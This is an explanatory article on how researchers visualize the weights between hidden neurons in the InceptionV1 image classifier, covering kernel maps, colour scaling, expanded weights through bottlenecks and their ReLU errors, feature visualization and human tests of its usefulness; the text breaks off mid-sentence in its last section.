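# Visualizing the convolution weights between interpretable neurons in InceptionV1

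## InceptionV1 and why its hidden weights are hard to look at

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of them breeds of dog. Its computation depends on nearly seven million weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Weight visualization means drawing these numbers so that a person can see which parts of the network excite or inhibit which others. This is an old and easy practice for the first layer of a network. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, extended it to InceptionV1's hidden layers, which lie between the image and the final answer. They reported that they could read small algorithms off the drawings. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the methods.

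### What a convolution computes

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional grids, called channels, and produces a new stack. The input has three channels, which hold the red, green and blue values of every pixel. In deeper layers, each channel holds the responses, or activations, of one learned detector at every position in the image. For example, a vertical edge detector produces large numbers wherever the image has a vertical edge. The researchers who visualized the weights call a whole channel a neuron, or unit, because the same computation fills every cell of the grid.

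To fill one cell, a convolution takes a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions, in all input channels at once. It multiplies each number in the window by a weight and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The total then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With dx and dy for the position inside the window, i for the input channel and o for the output channel, the rule is:

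out(x, y, o) = max(0, bias(o) + Σ W[dx, dy, i, o] × in(x + dx, y + dy, i))

The sum runs over every dx, dy and i. The array W holds the weights and has four dimensions: relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the output channel leaves a three-dimensional block of all the weights that feed one neuron. Fixing the input channel as well leaves a two-dimensional grid of perhaps 25 numbers. This grid is called a kernel map, and it is the basic unit of nearly all the displays. It has one cell for each relative position, with a colour for the sign of the weight and a shade for its strength.

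A positive weight in the upper left cell of a kernel map means that when the input neuron fires up and to the left of a point, the output neuron fires more strongly at that point. A negative weight there means that it fires less. This works because ReLU removes negative activations from the layer below. It doesn't always hold in the first layer, where the inputs are pixel values with their average subtracted and can be negative. There, a negative weight on a darker-than-average pixel raises the output.

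### The layers of InceptionV1

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it set a new state of the art. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, counting every convolution in sequence. Papers that visualize the weights use larger blocks. By their count, the network starts with three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, whose windows measure 7 by 7, 1 by 1 and 3 by 3. Nine compound layers follow: mixed3a and mixed3b, then mixed4a to mixed4e, then mixed5a and mixed5b. A number after the layer name identifies a neuron, so "mixed3b 379" is channel 379 of mixed3b.

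A mixed layer runs four branches in parallel on the same input. The first is a 1x1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position. The second ends in a 3x3 convolution and the third in a 5x5 convolution. The fourth takes the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies a 1x1 convolution. The layer stacks the channels from all four branches into one output. The branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels in mixed3a (256 in total) and 128, 192, 96 and 64 in mixed3b (480 in total).

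Large convolutions over many channels take a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1x1 convolution, called a bottleneck, before the 3x3 and 5x5 convolutions to reduce the number of channels. Before the 5x5 convolution of mixed3b, the bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32. A direct 5x5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need 25 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 weights. With the bottleneck, the branch needs 8,192 weights for the 1x1 convolution and 76,800 for the 5x5 convolution, about a seventh as many in total. The bottleneck also makes the weights harder to read, because no single stored weight connects a neuron in mixed3a to a neuron in this branch of mixed3b.

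Most of the published drawings are of the first five layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b, which the researchers call early vision. These layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons, 1,056 in total. The second layer, conv2d1, is easy to miss in the original description of the architecture, where it appears only as a reduction step before the 3x3 convolution.

### Why the first layer is an exception

A neuron in conv2d0 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 incoming weights. Each of the 49 positions has three weights, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a coloured pixel. Rescaled to remove negative values, the weights form a small picture that looks like the pattern that excites the neuron. In InceptionV1, as in other vision models, most of these pictures show either a striped edge or a contrast between two colours.

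Researchers have long published such pictures. The best known show all 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, and appeared in the 2012 article by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain that this worked because the filters measure 11 by 11, large enough for a pattern to show, and their three channels are colours.

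The pictures also had practical uses. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, saw that AlexNet's first layer had very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that their images of the second layer showed artefacts from a window that moved four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters to 7 by 7 and halved the step, and classification improved. They also observed that visualization mostly stopped at the first layer, because it was the only one whose features could be projected directly into pixels. To study hidden layers, they ran a strong activation backwards through the network, layer by layer, to recover the part of a photograph that had caused it, but this did not show the hidden weights themselves.

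The colouring trick doesn't work in a hidden layer, because the input channels aren't colours. A neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b depends on 256 channels at each of 25 positions. One can still print the weights as grey squares. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show the filters of a second and third layer this way in *Lecture 8* of a University of Washington course on neural networks, and remark that they are "not that interesting".

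### Weights, activations and attributions

Researchers had other ways to look inside hidden layers, most of which displayed activations or attributions. These can look much like weights, since all three may be drawn as coloured grids, but they give different information about the network.

A weight is part of the network and stays the same for every image. An activation is the number a neuron produces at one position in a particular image. An attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to some later result on that image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), which studied the same network, computed attribution as the activation times the rate at which the later result rises with the activation. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 3 and each further unit would add 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", its attribution to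 that score is 0.6. The paper used this simple rule but warned that every existing attribution method was probably somewhat wrong.

Between two adjacent layers, an input cell's contribution to an output neuron is its activation times the weight, as long as the output neuron is above zero. Only the weight stays the same from one photograph to the next, so it is the natural thing to study when asking what the network does in general. But the weight doesn't show how often the input neuron fires, and a large weight from a neuron that almost never fires may matter little in practice.

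### The Circuits thread

In 2018 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began trying to explain neurons through their weights, and he built the first tools for doing so. Gabriel Goh extended the work and described the mechanisms of several neurons. Nick Cammarata applied it to larger groups of neurons and closely studied those that detect curves, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a family that detects a change from fine to coarse texture. (A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect variants of one feature, such as curves in different orientations.) Olah presented the ideas in a talk in 2019. In March 2020 the online journal Distill opened the Circuits thread, a running collection of short exploratory articles with invited commentary. Its first essay was *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), and the thread is named after their term "circuit", which means a set of features and the weights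 that join them. *Visualizing Weights*, published in February 2021, grew out of a document Olah had written to explain drawing techniques that the earlier articles had used without much comment.

Activations were already fairly easy to display, but Voss and colleagues thought the weights were worth studying too. They compare a trained network to a compiled program for which nobody has the source code. The weights correspond to the machine instructions, and an account of the program that omits them leaves out how it works. They also point to neuroscience, where researchers work hard to map which nerve cells connect to which, even though such a map does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. All of this information is readily available for an artificial network, and Voss and colleagues were surprised that so few people looked at it. Earlier researchers had reasoned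 by hand about the weights of toy networks and published statistics on the weights of large ones. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the Circuits project had matched the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

Olah and colleagues also wanted testable claims. A claim about a whole network is hard to prove wrong, but a claim about a few neurons and the weights between them lets researchers predict what will change if they edit those weights.

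### Three barriers, and the displays that answer them

Voss and colleagues suggest three barriers that may have kept researchers away from hidden weights.

The first difficulty is context. A kernel map may show a clear arc of positive weights, but the reader can't interpret it without knowing what the neurons at its two ends detect. In the first layer, the weights connect to the image's colour channels, so the colours provide this context. For hidden layers, Voss and colleagues place a feature visualization at each end of the map, which is a synthetic image optimized to make the neuron respond strongly. They compare these images to the variable names an engineer makes up when reverse engineering a compiled program.

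Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that the synthetic images can be hard to interpret, in which case the method only moves the problem from the weights to the features. Olah (2020) acknowledged this dependence in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, saying that one must understand the neurons correctly before one can understand the weights between them. The group then believed it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. Drawings of early layers were therefore better supported than drawings of late ones.

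Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, mixed4e 55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two such neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" traced the problem to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In its example, mixed4c has a car detector, and the next layer spreads that detector's signal over neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs.

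The second barrier is that the interesting interaction may not lie between adjacent layers, most often because of bottlenecks. The bottleneck before the 5x5 convolution in mixed3b compresses information from 256 channels into 32, so those 32 are often polysemantic, and a map of the weights from one of them is hard to read. Voss and colleagues skip the bottleneck by multiplying its weights with those of the next convolution and drawing the product, as if the two were one layer. The product leaves out the ReLU between them. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues regard such non-linear steps as a reason for caution about hidden weights in general.

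The third barrier is the number of connections. Between mixed3a and mixed3b alone there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of neurons, each with its own kernel map. One way to handle this is to draw only a chosen neuron's strongest connections as small multiples, which are maps of the same size and scale placed side by side. If two families of related neurons interact, the maps can form a grid, with one family as rows and the other as columns.

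The other response is to compress the weights. Voss and colleagues favour one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates the weights from hundreds of input channels with two or three components. Each component has a channel factor, which combines input neurons in fixed proportions, and a spatial factor, which maps where that combination excites or inhibits. Only the channel factor must be non-negative. With three components, each position again has three numbers, so a hidden neuron's weights can be shown in red, green and blue like those of the first layer, although each colour now stands for a mixture of neurons that still needs a label.

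## Drawing one connection as a signed map

The kernel map from any neuron in mixed3a to mixed3b 379 contains 25 weights. To draw it, a researcher picks a colour for each sign, decides how large a weight must be to get the deepest shade, and colours one square per weight. Unlike selecting the weights, colouring them requires judgement, and a poor choice can make an inhibitory connection look excitatory.

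### Colour and scale

Kernel maps need a diverging colour scale, such as one that runs from blue for negative weights through white to red for positive ones. White has to fall on zero, but the plotting library Matplotlib by default stretches the scale from the smallest value in the grid to the largest. If the weights run from -2 to 4, white falls on 1, and a weight of zero appears pale blue, as if it were slightly inhibitory. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* plots one dataset with both this default scale and a scale centred on zero. According to Matplotlib's documentation, the centred scale uses the largest absolute value as its limit on both sides. Here it would run from -4 to 4, and a weight of -2 would be halfway between white and the darkest blue.

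The ordinary scale is most misleading when all the weights have the same sign. If they run from -0.9 to -0.1, it shows -0.1, the weakest weight, in the deepest red, so a reader would see strong excitation in a map that contains none. This case is realistic because InceptionV1 has neurons whose large weights are nearly all negative.

The other choice is which weight gets the deepest shade. Suppose one input neuron's strongest weight is 0.4 and another's is 0.04, and the two maps have the same shape. If each map has its own scale, they look identical. On a shared scale, the second map is almost white, so the reader can see that the first input has ten times the effect for the same activation. But the shape of the second map is then almost invisible. A logarithmic scale on both sides of zero would make the shape visible again, but it would make a tenfold difference in strength look small.

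Some published figures don't keep the weights' original units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a Circuits article about neurons that respond to a change from fine to coarse texture, normalizes the weights in one figure to between -1 and 1. This makes the spatial patterns easy to compare, but readers can't use the shades to compare strengths with those in another figure.

Even on a shared scale, a shade shows only the effect per unit of activation. Doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU neuron in a mixed layer, and halving all the weights leading out of it, would not change the network's output. But the maps into that neuron would look twice as strong, and the maps out of it half as strong. It is therefore safest to compare the maps of two inputs to the same neuron when the inputs have activations of similar size.

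A signed map can also be drawn without colour. Matplotlib's example *Hinton diagrams* draws positive weights as white squares and negative weights as black ones, and sizes each square by the weight's strength. A zero weight has no square, which distinguishes it from a weak one.

### From cells to places in the image

The centre of a kernel map stands for the output neuron's own position, and each other cell stands for an offset from it. Neural network software doesn't flip the kernel, as the textbook definition of convolution does, so up and left in the map are up and left in the image. The direction reverses when viewed from the input neuron, so a positive upper left cell means that the input neuron's activity raises the output down and to the right of itself. The same weights apply everywhere, so the map doesn't show where in a photograph this happens.

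The size of a step depends on the layer. According to Szegedy and colleagues' figures, mixed3a and mixed3b divide the 224-pixel image into 28 by 28 cells, so neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. The step is 16 pixels in the mixed4 layers and 32 in the mixed5 layers. In a 5 by 5 map from mixed3a to mixed3b, the centres of the first and last cells in a row are therefore only 32 pixels apart.

The output neuron responds to a much larger part of the image than that, because each input neuron already covers a patch of its own. The window sizes and steps of the earlier layers imply a patch 59 pixels wide for a neuron in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a, and 91 pixels wide for a mixed3b neuron that takes input from it. The patches behind two neighbouring cells overlap almost entirely, so a kernel map is a poor guide to which pixels affect the output neuron. A red cell in the left column means that the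 input neuron's pattern, centred 16 pixels to the left, excites the output neuron, but the pattern may extend past the centre of the output neuron's patch.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a neuron, mixed3a 110, whose maps from conv2d2 are mostly of two kinds. Some are positive on the left and negative on the right, and the others are the reverse. In the first kind, whatever the input neuron detects excites mixed3a 110 when it is on the left and inhibits it when it is on the right. The article also notes that the weights in each column follow a 1-2-1 pattern, like the Sobel filter, a standard hand-designed edge detector, although mixed3a 110 responds to a change in texture rather than brightness.

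### Maps of weights that the network does not store

In the branches with a bottleneck, the network stores two sets of weights where the map shows one, so a researcher has to compute the grid before drawing it. Let U[c, b] be the weight from input channel c to bottleneck channel b, and V[x, y, b, n] the weight from bottleneck channel b to output neuron n at offset (x, y). The multiplied-out weight is:

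W[x, y, c, n] = Σ U[c, b] × V[x, y, b, n]

The sum runs over all bottleneck channels b. Each term is one route from the input neuron to the output neuron, and its strength is the product of the two weights along that route. Equivalently, output neuron n has one stored 5 by 5 grid for each bottleneck channel, and the map for input c is the sum of these grids, each multiplied by U[c, b].

In the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, multiplying out the 84,992 stored weights gives 614,400 numbers to display, which can't all vary independently. At each offset, they form a table with 256 rows, one per input, and 96 columns, one per output. Each column is a weighted sum of the same 32 columns of U, one per bottleneck channel, so the table has rank at most 32. If two mixed3a neurons have nearly the same 32 weights into the bottleneck, their maps look nearly the same for each of the 96 outputs. A pattern that recurs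 across many maps in this branch is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the maps were independent.

What a reader should expect to see depends on the branch. The layer stacks its branches in a fixed order, so the channel number is enough to identify it:

| Branch of mixed3b | Channels | Kernel map | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 0–127 | one number | a stored weight |
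| 3x3 | 128–319 | 3 by 3 | products through 128 bottleneck channels |
| 5x5 | 320–415 | 5 by 5 | products through 32 bottleneck channels |
| Pooling | 416–479 | 3 by 3, all cells equal | a stored weight, copied nine times |

In this layer, 288 of the 480 neurons have maps made of products. In PyTorch's version of the network, the "5x5" branch uses 3 by 3 windows, so its maps have 9 cells instead of 25. This is listed as a known bug in a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*.

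There is good reason to treat the two convolutions as one. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a follow-up to the original design, describes the reduction layers as a special case of factorizing a convolution, or splitting it into parts that take less computation. According to the paper, nearby activations in a vision network are highly correlated, so a layer can compress them before combining them and lose little. Olah and colleagues also find it useful to treat the pair as a single low-rank matrix.

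*Visualizing Weights* calls the product of the arrays "expanded weights" and computes it from gradients instead of multiplying the arrays by hand. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. In a network with only linear steps, the gradient of an output neuron with respect to an input neuron is exactly the multiplied-out weight. The software therefore removes each non-linear step or replaces it with the closest linear one, then takes the gradient. With this method, the user doesn't need to know how the network stores its weights.

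ProGamerGov (2020) added this method to Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch. According to the public discussion of the code, the implementation replaces ReLUs with identity layers and max pooling with average pooling. It then takes the gradient of the output neuron's activation at the centre of the grid with respect to the earlier layer, and crops the result to the size of the window.

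The cropping step at first had an error that would have misled readers of the maps. Cutting a 5 by 5 window out of a 14 by 14 grid leaves 4.5 cells on each side. Python rounds 3.5 up to 4 but rounds 4.5 down to 4, so the code worked for the other common sizes but failed for this one. In a test, the window was one cell off, with an empty row at the bottom and an empty column on the right. The mixed4 layers all have 14 by 14 grids, where one cell corresponds to 16 pixels of the image. A reviewer suggested always rounding up, which fixed the error.

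### The error from the missing ReLU

Szegedy and colleagues put a ReLU after every reduction layer, so a bottleneck channel can't pass on a negative number. The multiplied-out map is calculated as if it could. For example, suppose one input neuron feeds two bottleneck channels with weights U = (1, -1), and those channels feed the output neuron with weights V = (0.5, 0.3) at some offset. The map's value at that offset is 1 × 0.5 + (-1) × 0.3 = 0.2.

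If the input neuron fires at strength 1 and all other inputs and the biases are zero, the first bottleneck channel receives 1 and passes it on. The second receives -1, which its ReLU turns into 0. The true effect on the output neuron's total is therefore 0.5, which is 2.5 times the value on the map.

Suppose instead that other inputs have already raised both bottleneck channels to 2. When the input neuron fires, the first rises to 3 and the second falls to 1. Neither reaches zero, so the total changes by 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2, exactly as the map shows. Other inputs can also hold the first channel well below zero before its ReLU while the second stays active. Then only the second channel transmits a change, so the effect is -0.3, and the input neuron inhibits the output neuron even though the map shows the connection as excitatory.

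| State of the two bottleneck channels | True effect | Map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only the first active | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the second active | -0.3 | 0.2 |
| Both at zero | 0 | 0.2 |

The same reasoning applies to the real bottleneck, which has 32 routes. If all the products have the same sign, the map has the right sign, and clipping can only make the true effect weaker. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, the map shows a faint colour where the true effect may be strong in either direction. A faint cell is therefore less reliable in a multiplied-out map than in a map of stored weights. How often this happens depends on how often the bottleneck channels are at zero on real photographs, which the weights alone don't determine.

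*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that a model without its non-linearities is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior", but defends the maps as a guide to how the neurons in between would have affected the later ones if they had fired. This defence is reasonable. A multiplied-out map therefore supports claims about what a connection tends to do, but a claim about a particular image also needs the activations.

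### Single numbers and pooled maps

Some maps have no spatial pattern. Conv2d1 is a 1x1 convolution, so each of its 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections is one number, which the Circuits researchers draw as a single coloured line between two neurons. Many neurons in conv2d0 detect an edge with a dark side and a light side, and they tend to come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Some conv2d1 neurons have positive weights from both members of such a pair. Those two numbers are enough to show that the conv2d1 neuron responds to an edge in that orientation whichever side is dark.

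The pooling branches need a different convention. A neuron there takes the largest activation of an input channel within a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and multiplies it by one weight. The Circuits researchers draw this weight as a square with the same colour in all nine cells. The square correctly shows that the input neuron counts equally wherever it fires in the neighbourhood, but it misleads a reader who adds up the cells. With a weight of 0.4, an input that fires at strength 1 contributes 0.4 whether it fires in one cell or all nine, although the nine cells add up to 3.6.

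Average pooling, the substitute in ProGamerGov's code, instead spreads the 0.4 over the nine cells, about 0.044 in each. The total is correct when the input fires everywhere, but only a ninth of the correct value when the input fires in one place. On a shared colour scale, the same connection would look nine times fainter than under the copying convention, so a reader needs to know which convention a figure uses.

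Pooling also affects every map from conv2d2 to mixed3a. Between these layers, the network takes the maximum over 3 by 3 neighbourhoods in steps of two, which reduces the grid from 56 by 56 positions to 28 by 28. Each cell in a 3 by 3 map corresponds to one pooled position, whose value is the strongest activation among nine conv2d2 positions spaced 4 pixels apart. The map can't show which of the nine positions it came from. Neighbouring pools overlap, so the map's nine cells together cover a square of 7 by 7 conv2d2 positions.

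### A detector built from inhibition

A black-and-white detector in mixed3a has one of the simplest circuits in early vision. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. Its map is nearly all blue, so its inputs seem mostly to suppress it. The Circuits researchers summarize what it computes as NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

ReLU explains how this works. Suppose the neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of -1 from each of several colour detectors. On a grey patch none of the detectors fire, so the total is 1 and the neuron fires. If any one of them fires at strength 1, the total falls to 0 and the neuron doesn't fire. A second colour would lower the total to -1, which ReLU turns into 0, so one colour suppresses the neuron as completely as several. This is why the formula has an OR in it. Kernel maps don't include the bias, although the neuron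 in this example couldn't fire without it.

Maps of weights are well suited to finding this kind of mechanism. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) observes that researchers have studied inhibition in vision models far less than excitation, and that ReLU makes the usual tools a poor fit for studying it. A strongly inhibited neuron and a neuron with no input may both have an activation of zero, so activations alone don't distinguish them. A map of the weights shows negative weights as clearly as positive ones. Gabriel Goh, one of the Circuits researchers, found an early recurring pattern in which negative weights make neurons more specialized.

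In the next layer, the neuron mixed3b 208 responds to black and white at the centre of its window. *Visualizing Weights* shows that its strongest inputs are five black-and-white detectors in mixed3a, which distinguish black and white from colour. Those five maps don't make the overall effect obvious, so the article multiplies the weights back one more layer and draws the eighteen strongest connections from conv2d2. If a colour neuron inhibits a black-and-white detector that excites mixed3b 208, the product is negative. Together, the eighteen maps show that mixed3b 208 responds to an absence of colour in the centre. Multiplying across a whole layer ignores more non-linear steps than skipping a bottleneck does, and opposite effects can then cancel entirely.

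### A head on the correct side

The black-and-white detector depends mostly on the signs of its weights, but for a group of neurons in the later layers, the position of the weights matters as much. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers and has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and later neurons respond to both.

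The circuit includes units that detect a head together with a neck. The maps from head detectors to these units are positive only on the side where the head of a dog facing a given direction would be, so a head on the other side doesn't excite the unit. A cruder unit that responded to a head and a neck anywhere in the window would have a map that was positive all over. Both units would have the same list of strongest inputs, so the spatial map is needed to tell them apart.

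The neurons that combine the two pathways respond to heads facing either way, but their response still depends on the head's position. Olah and colleagues found that the region of excitation extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation. This compensates for the snout sitting to one side of the head, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing dogs can converge on the same point.

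## Using synthetic images to say what a connection joins

To read the dog-head maps, a person must already know which neurons detect heads and which detect necks. The Circuits researchers usually learned this from feature visualizations of the two neurons each map connects. Other researchers later tested how well these images describe the neurons.

### Making an image that excites a neuron

Feature visualization adjusts an image while keeping a network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit a set of images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described the standard version of the method and applied it to every channel of InceptionV1.

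The image starts as random noise. The network processes it, and the software combines the chosen neuron's activations over all positions into a score S. It then computes how S would change if each colour value of each pixel rose slightly, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises S:

image ← image + step size × ∂S/∂image

This is gradient ascent, and the software repeats it many times (2,560 for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*). The score can come from a whole channel, the activation at one position, the network's evidence for a class such as "Labrador retriever", or a weighted combination of several neurons. The second use of these images, described below, depends on weighted combinations.

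Without further constraints, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why. They suspect that convolutions and pooling operations that move more than one position at a time partly cause it, because these create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Regularization addresses the problem by adding constraints that push the image towards more natural structure. Penalizing fine detail is one way to do this, but it also suppresses genuine edges. Building in a learned model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the neuron or from that model.

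In their own, milder approach, the software shifts the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes patterns that excite the neuron only when every pixel is exactly in place. The software also stores the image as a set of frequencies instead of pixels, scaled so that fine detail doesn't dominate the steps. The finished visualization therefore depends on both the neuron and these settings.

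Optimizing an image is more complicated than searching a collection of photographs for those that excite the neuron most, but it can help separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies it. Dog eyes nearly always appear on dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a neuron responds to, whereas an optimized image can show an eye without a face.

### Showing more than one facet

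A single run gives a single image, and a neuron may respond to several kinds of input. *Feature Visualization* addresses this with a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another while each still excites the neuron. For each image, the software computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, with one entry for each pair of channels i and j in a layer:

G[i, j] = Σ act(x, y, i) × act(x, y, j)

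An entry is large if the two channels tend to fire at the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G records the image's textures and shapes but not their location. The software flattens each table into a vector and measures the cosine similarity between two images' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities over all pairs of images, and the software maximizes it together with the activations.

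The extra images can change the interpretation of a neuron. For mixed4a 143, plain optimization gives a picture with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them have a fur texture, which suggests that the neuron detects fur. Photographs that excite the neuron broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. In mixed5a, the same method shows that neuron 9 responds to several kinds of ball.

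The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and doesn't necessarily separate the facets in a natural way. The images for the ball neuron, for instance, don't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf and tennis balls. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that even a genuine example can mislead by showing only one facet, and that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also counts feature visualization among the methods that give up completeness to be easier to understand.

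### The image as a label

*Visualizing Weights* compares a neural network to a compiled program. It likens neurons to registers, storage slots with no meaningful names, and calls feature visualizations "automatic variable names". The images are appealing as labels because software can produce one for every neuron without human judgement, and a single image is often very informative.

The practice came from displays of activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduced the "semantic dictionary", which lists the neurons that fire at one position in a photograph, strongest first, with a visualization beside each. Readers see pictures of ears, snouts and fur instead of only labels like "channel 97" and "channel 143". Weight diagrams use the same pictures but show weights instead of activations, so they don't describe a particular photograph.

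Words would be easier to search and compare than pictures, but they lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it, but they would all get the same label. Some neurons may also detect patterns that no word describes well. A picture, though, leaves the reader to decide which of its properties matter. The first image of mixed4a 143 contained the fur, but nothing in it showed that the fur mattered and the eyes didn't.

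### One image for each kernel position

A kernel map fixes the input neuron and shows its weights at every position. One can also fix the position and look at the weights from every input neuron. In the notation of the first section, the weights at offset (dx, dy) into output neuron o form a vector with one number per input channel. The software can create an image that maximizes the corresponding weighted sum of activations in the earlier layer:

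S = Σ W[dx, dy, i, o] × act(i)

The sum runs over the input channels i. The resulting image shows the pattern that the weights at that position jointly detect. Repeating this for each position gives a grid of small images, laid out like the kernel.

*Visualizing Weights* demonstrates this grid on a car neuron. The upper positions in the grid show windows, and the lower positions show wheels. Olah and colleagues likewise describe the car detector in mixed4c, their example of superposition, as responding to windows at the top of its convolutional window and wheels at the bottom.

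A simplified, hypothetical example with two inputs shows how the grid relates to the kernel maps. A window detector has a weight of 0.5 to the car neuron in the top row and -0.2 in the bottom row, and a wheel detector has weights with these two values swapped.

| Position | Weight from window detector | Weight from wheel detector | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.5 | -0.2 | windows, no wheels |
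| Bottom row | -0.2 | 0.5 | wheels, no windows |

One kernel map would be red at the top and the other red at the bottom, and a reader would have to combine them. The grid combines them automatically. This helps much more in the real network, where a neuron in mixed4c takes input from 512 channels and has a kernel map for each.

The grid loses some information that the maps contain. It shows inhibition only as an absence. The top image has no wheels, but it would also have none if the weight from the wheel detector were zero. Optimizing for the same weights with their signs reversed could show what inhibits the neuron. The grid also doesn't show how strong the weights are, because a vector of tiny weights can produce as vivid an image as a vector of large ones. Its predecessor, the activation grid of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, has the same problem. It draws one image for the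 vector of activations at each position in a photograph. That paper scaled the area of each image by the size of its vector, and the same correction would work for weights.

A more serious failure occurs when a position responds to several different things. Suppose the weights at one position are 0.5 from a window detector and 0.5 from a dog-ear detector, and an image can raise the window detector to 10, the ear detector to 10, or each of them to 5. All three options give a score of 5, so the optimization may show only windows, only ears, or a confusing mixture, depending on the noise it started from. An image of windows would correctly show one thing the position responds to, but the reader couldn't tell from it that the position also responds to ears. The two separate kernel maps would have shown both. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that the grid can't capture such cases, which arise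 in neurons with several facets or unrelated meanings.

The same trouble had already appeared in activation grids. The code notebook *Activation Grids*, published as a companion to the 2018 article, notes that separate optimization of each position often gives incoherent results in high layers, such as dog snouts that face left in one picture and right in the next. Its improved version sorts the activation vectors into six overlapping groups and lets images with similar vectors share part of their content. Neighbouring pictures then agree with one another, but each position still gets a single image, so a second meaning can remain hidden. (*Visualizing Weights* also makes such images for the channel factors found by matrix factorization.)

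### How well people predict neurons from the images

If a visualization is a good label, a person who sees it should be able to predict what excites the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on hidden layers, using InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. Participants saw reference images for a neuron, then had to pick which of two new photographs excited it strongly, when the other hardly excited it. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

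In the first experiment, with ten participants, the references were nine images that strongly excited the neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of references. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others. Neurons that the 2017 article presented as easy to interpret were slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

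Borowski and colleagues used photographs as test images, which may seem to give the natural references an unfair advantage. They reply that users want to know how neurons behave on natural inputs. This reasoning also applies well to a weight diagram, since its purpose is to explain how the network classifies photographs.

Synthetic images might still be better at isolating causes, as their advocates had argued. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers, again on InceptionV1, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square hid the part that mattered most to the neuron in one copy and a part that mattered least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the neuron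 more.

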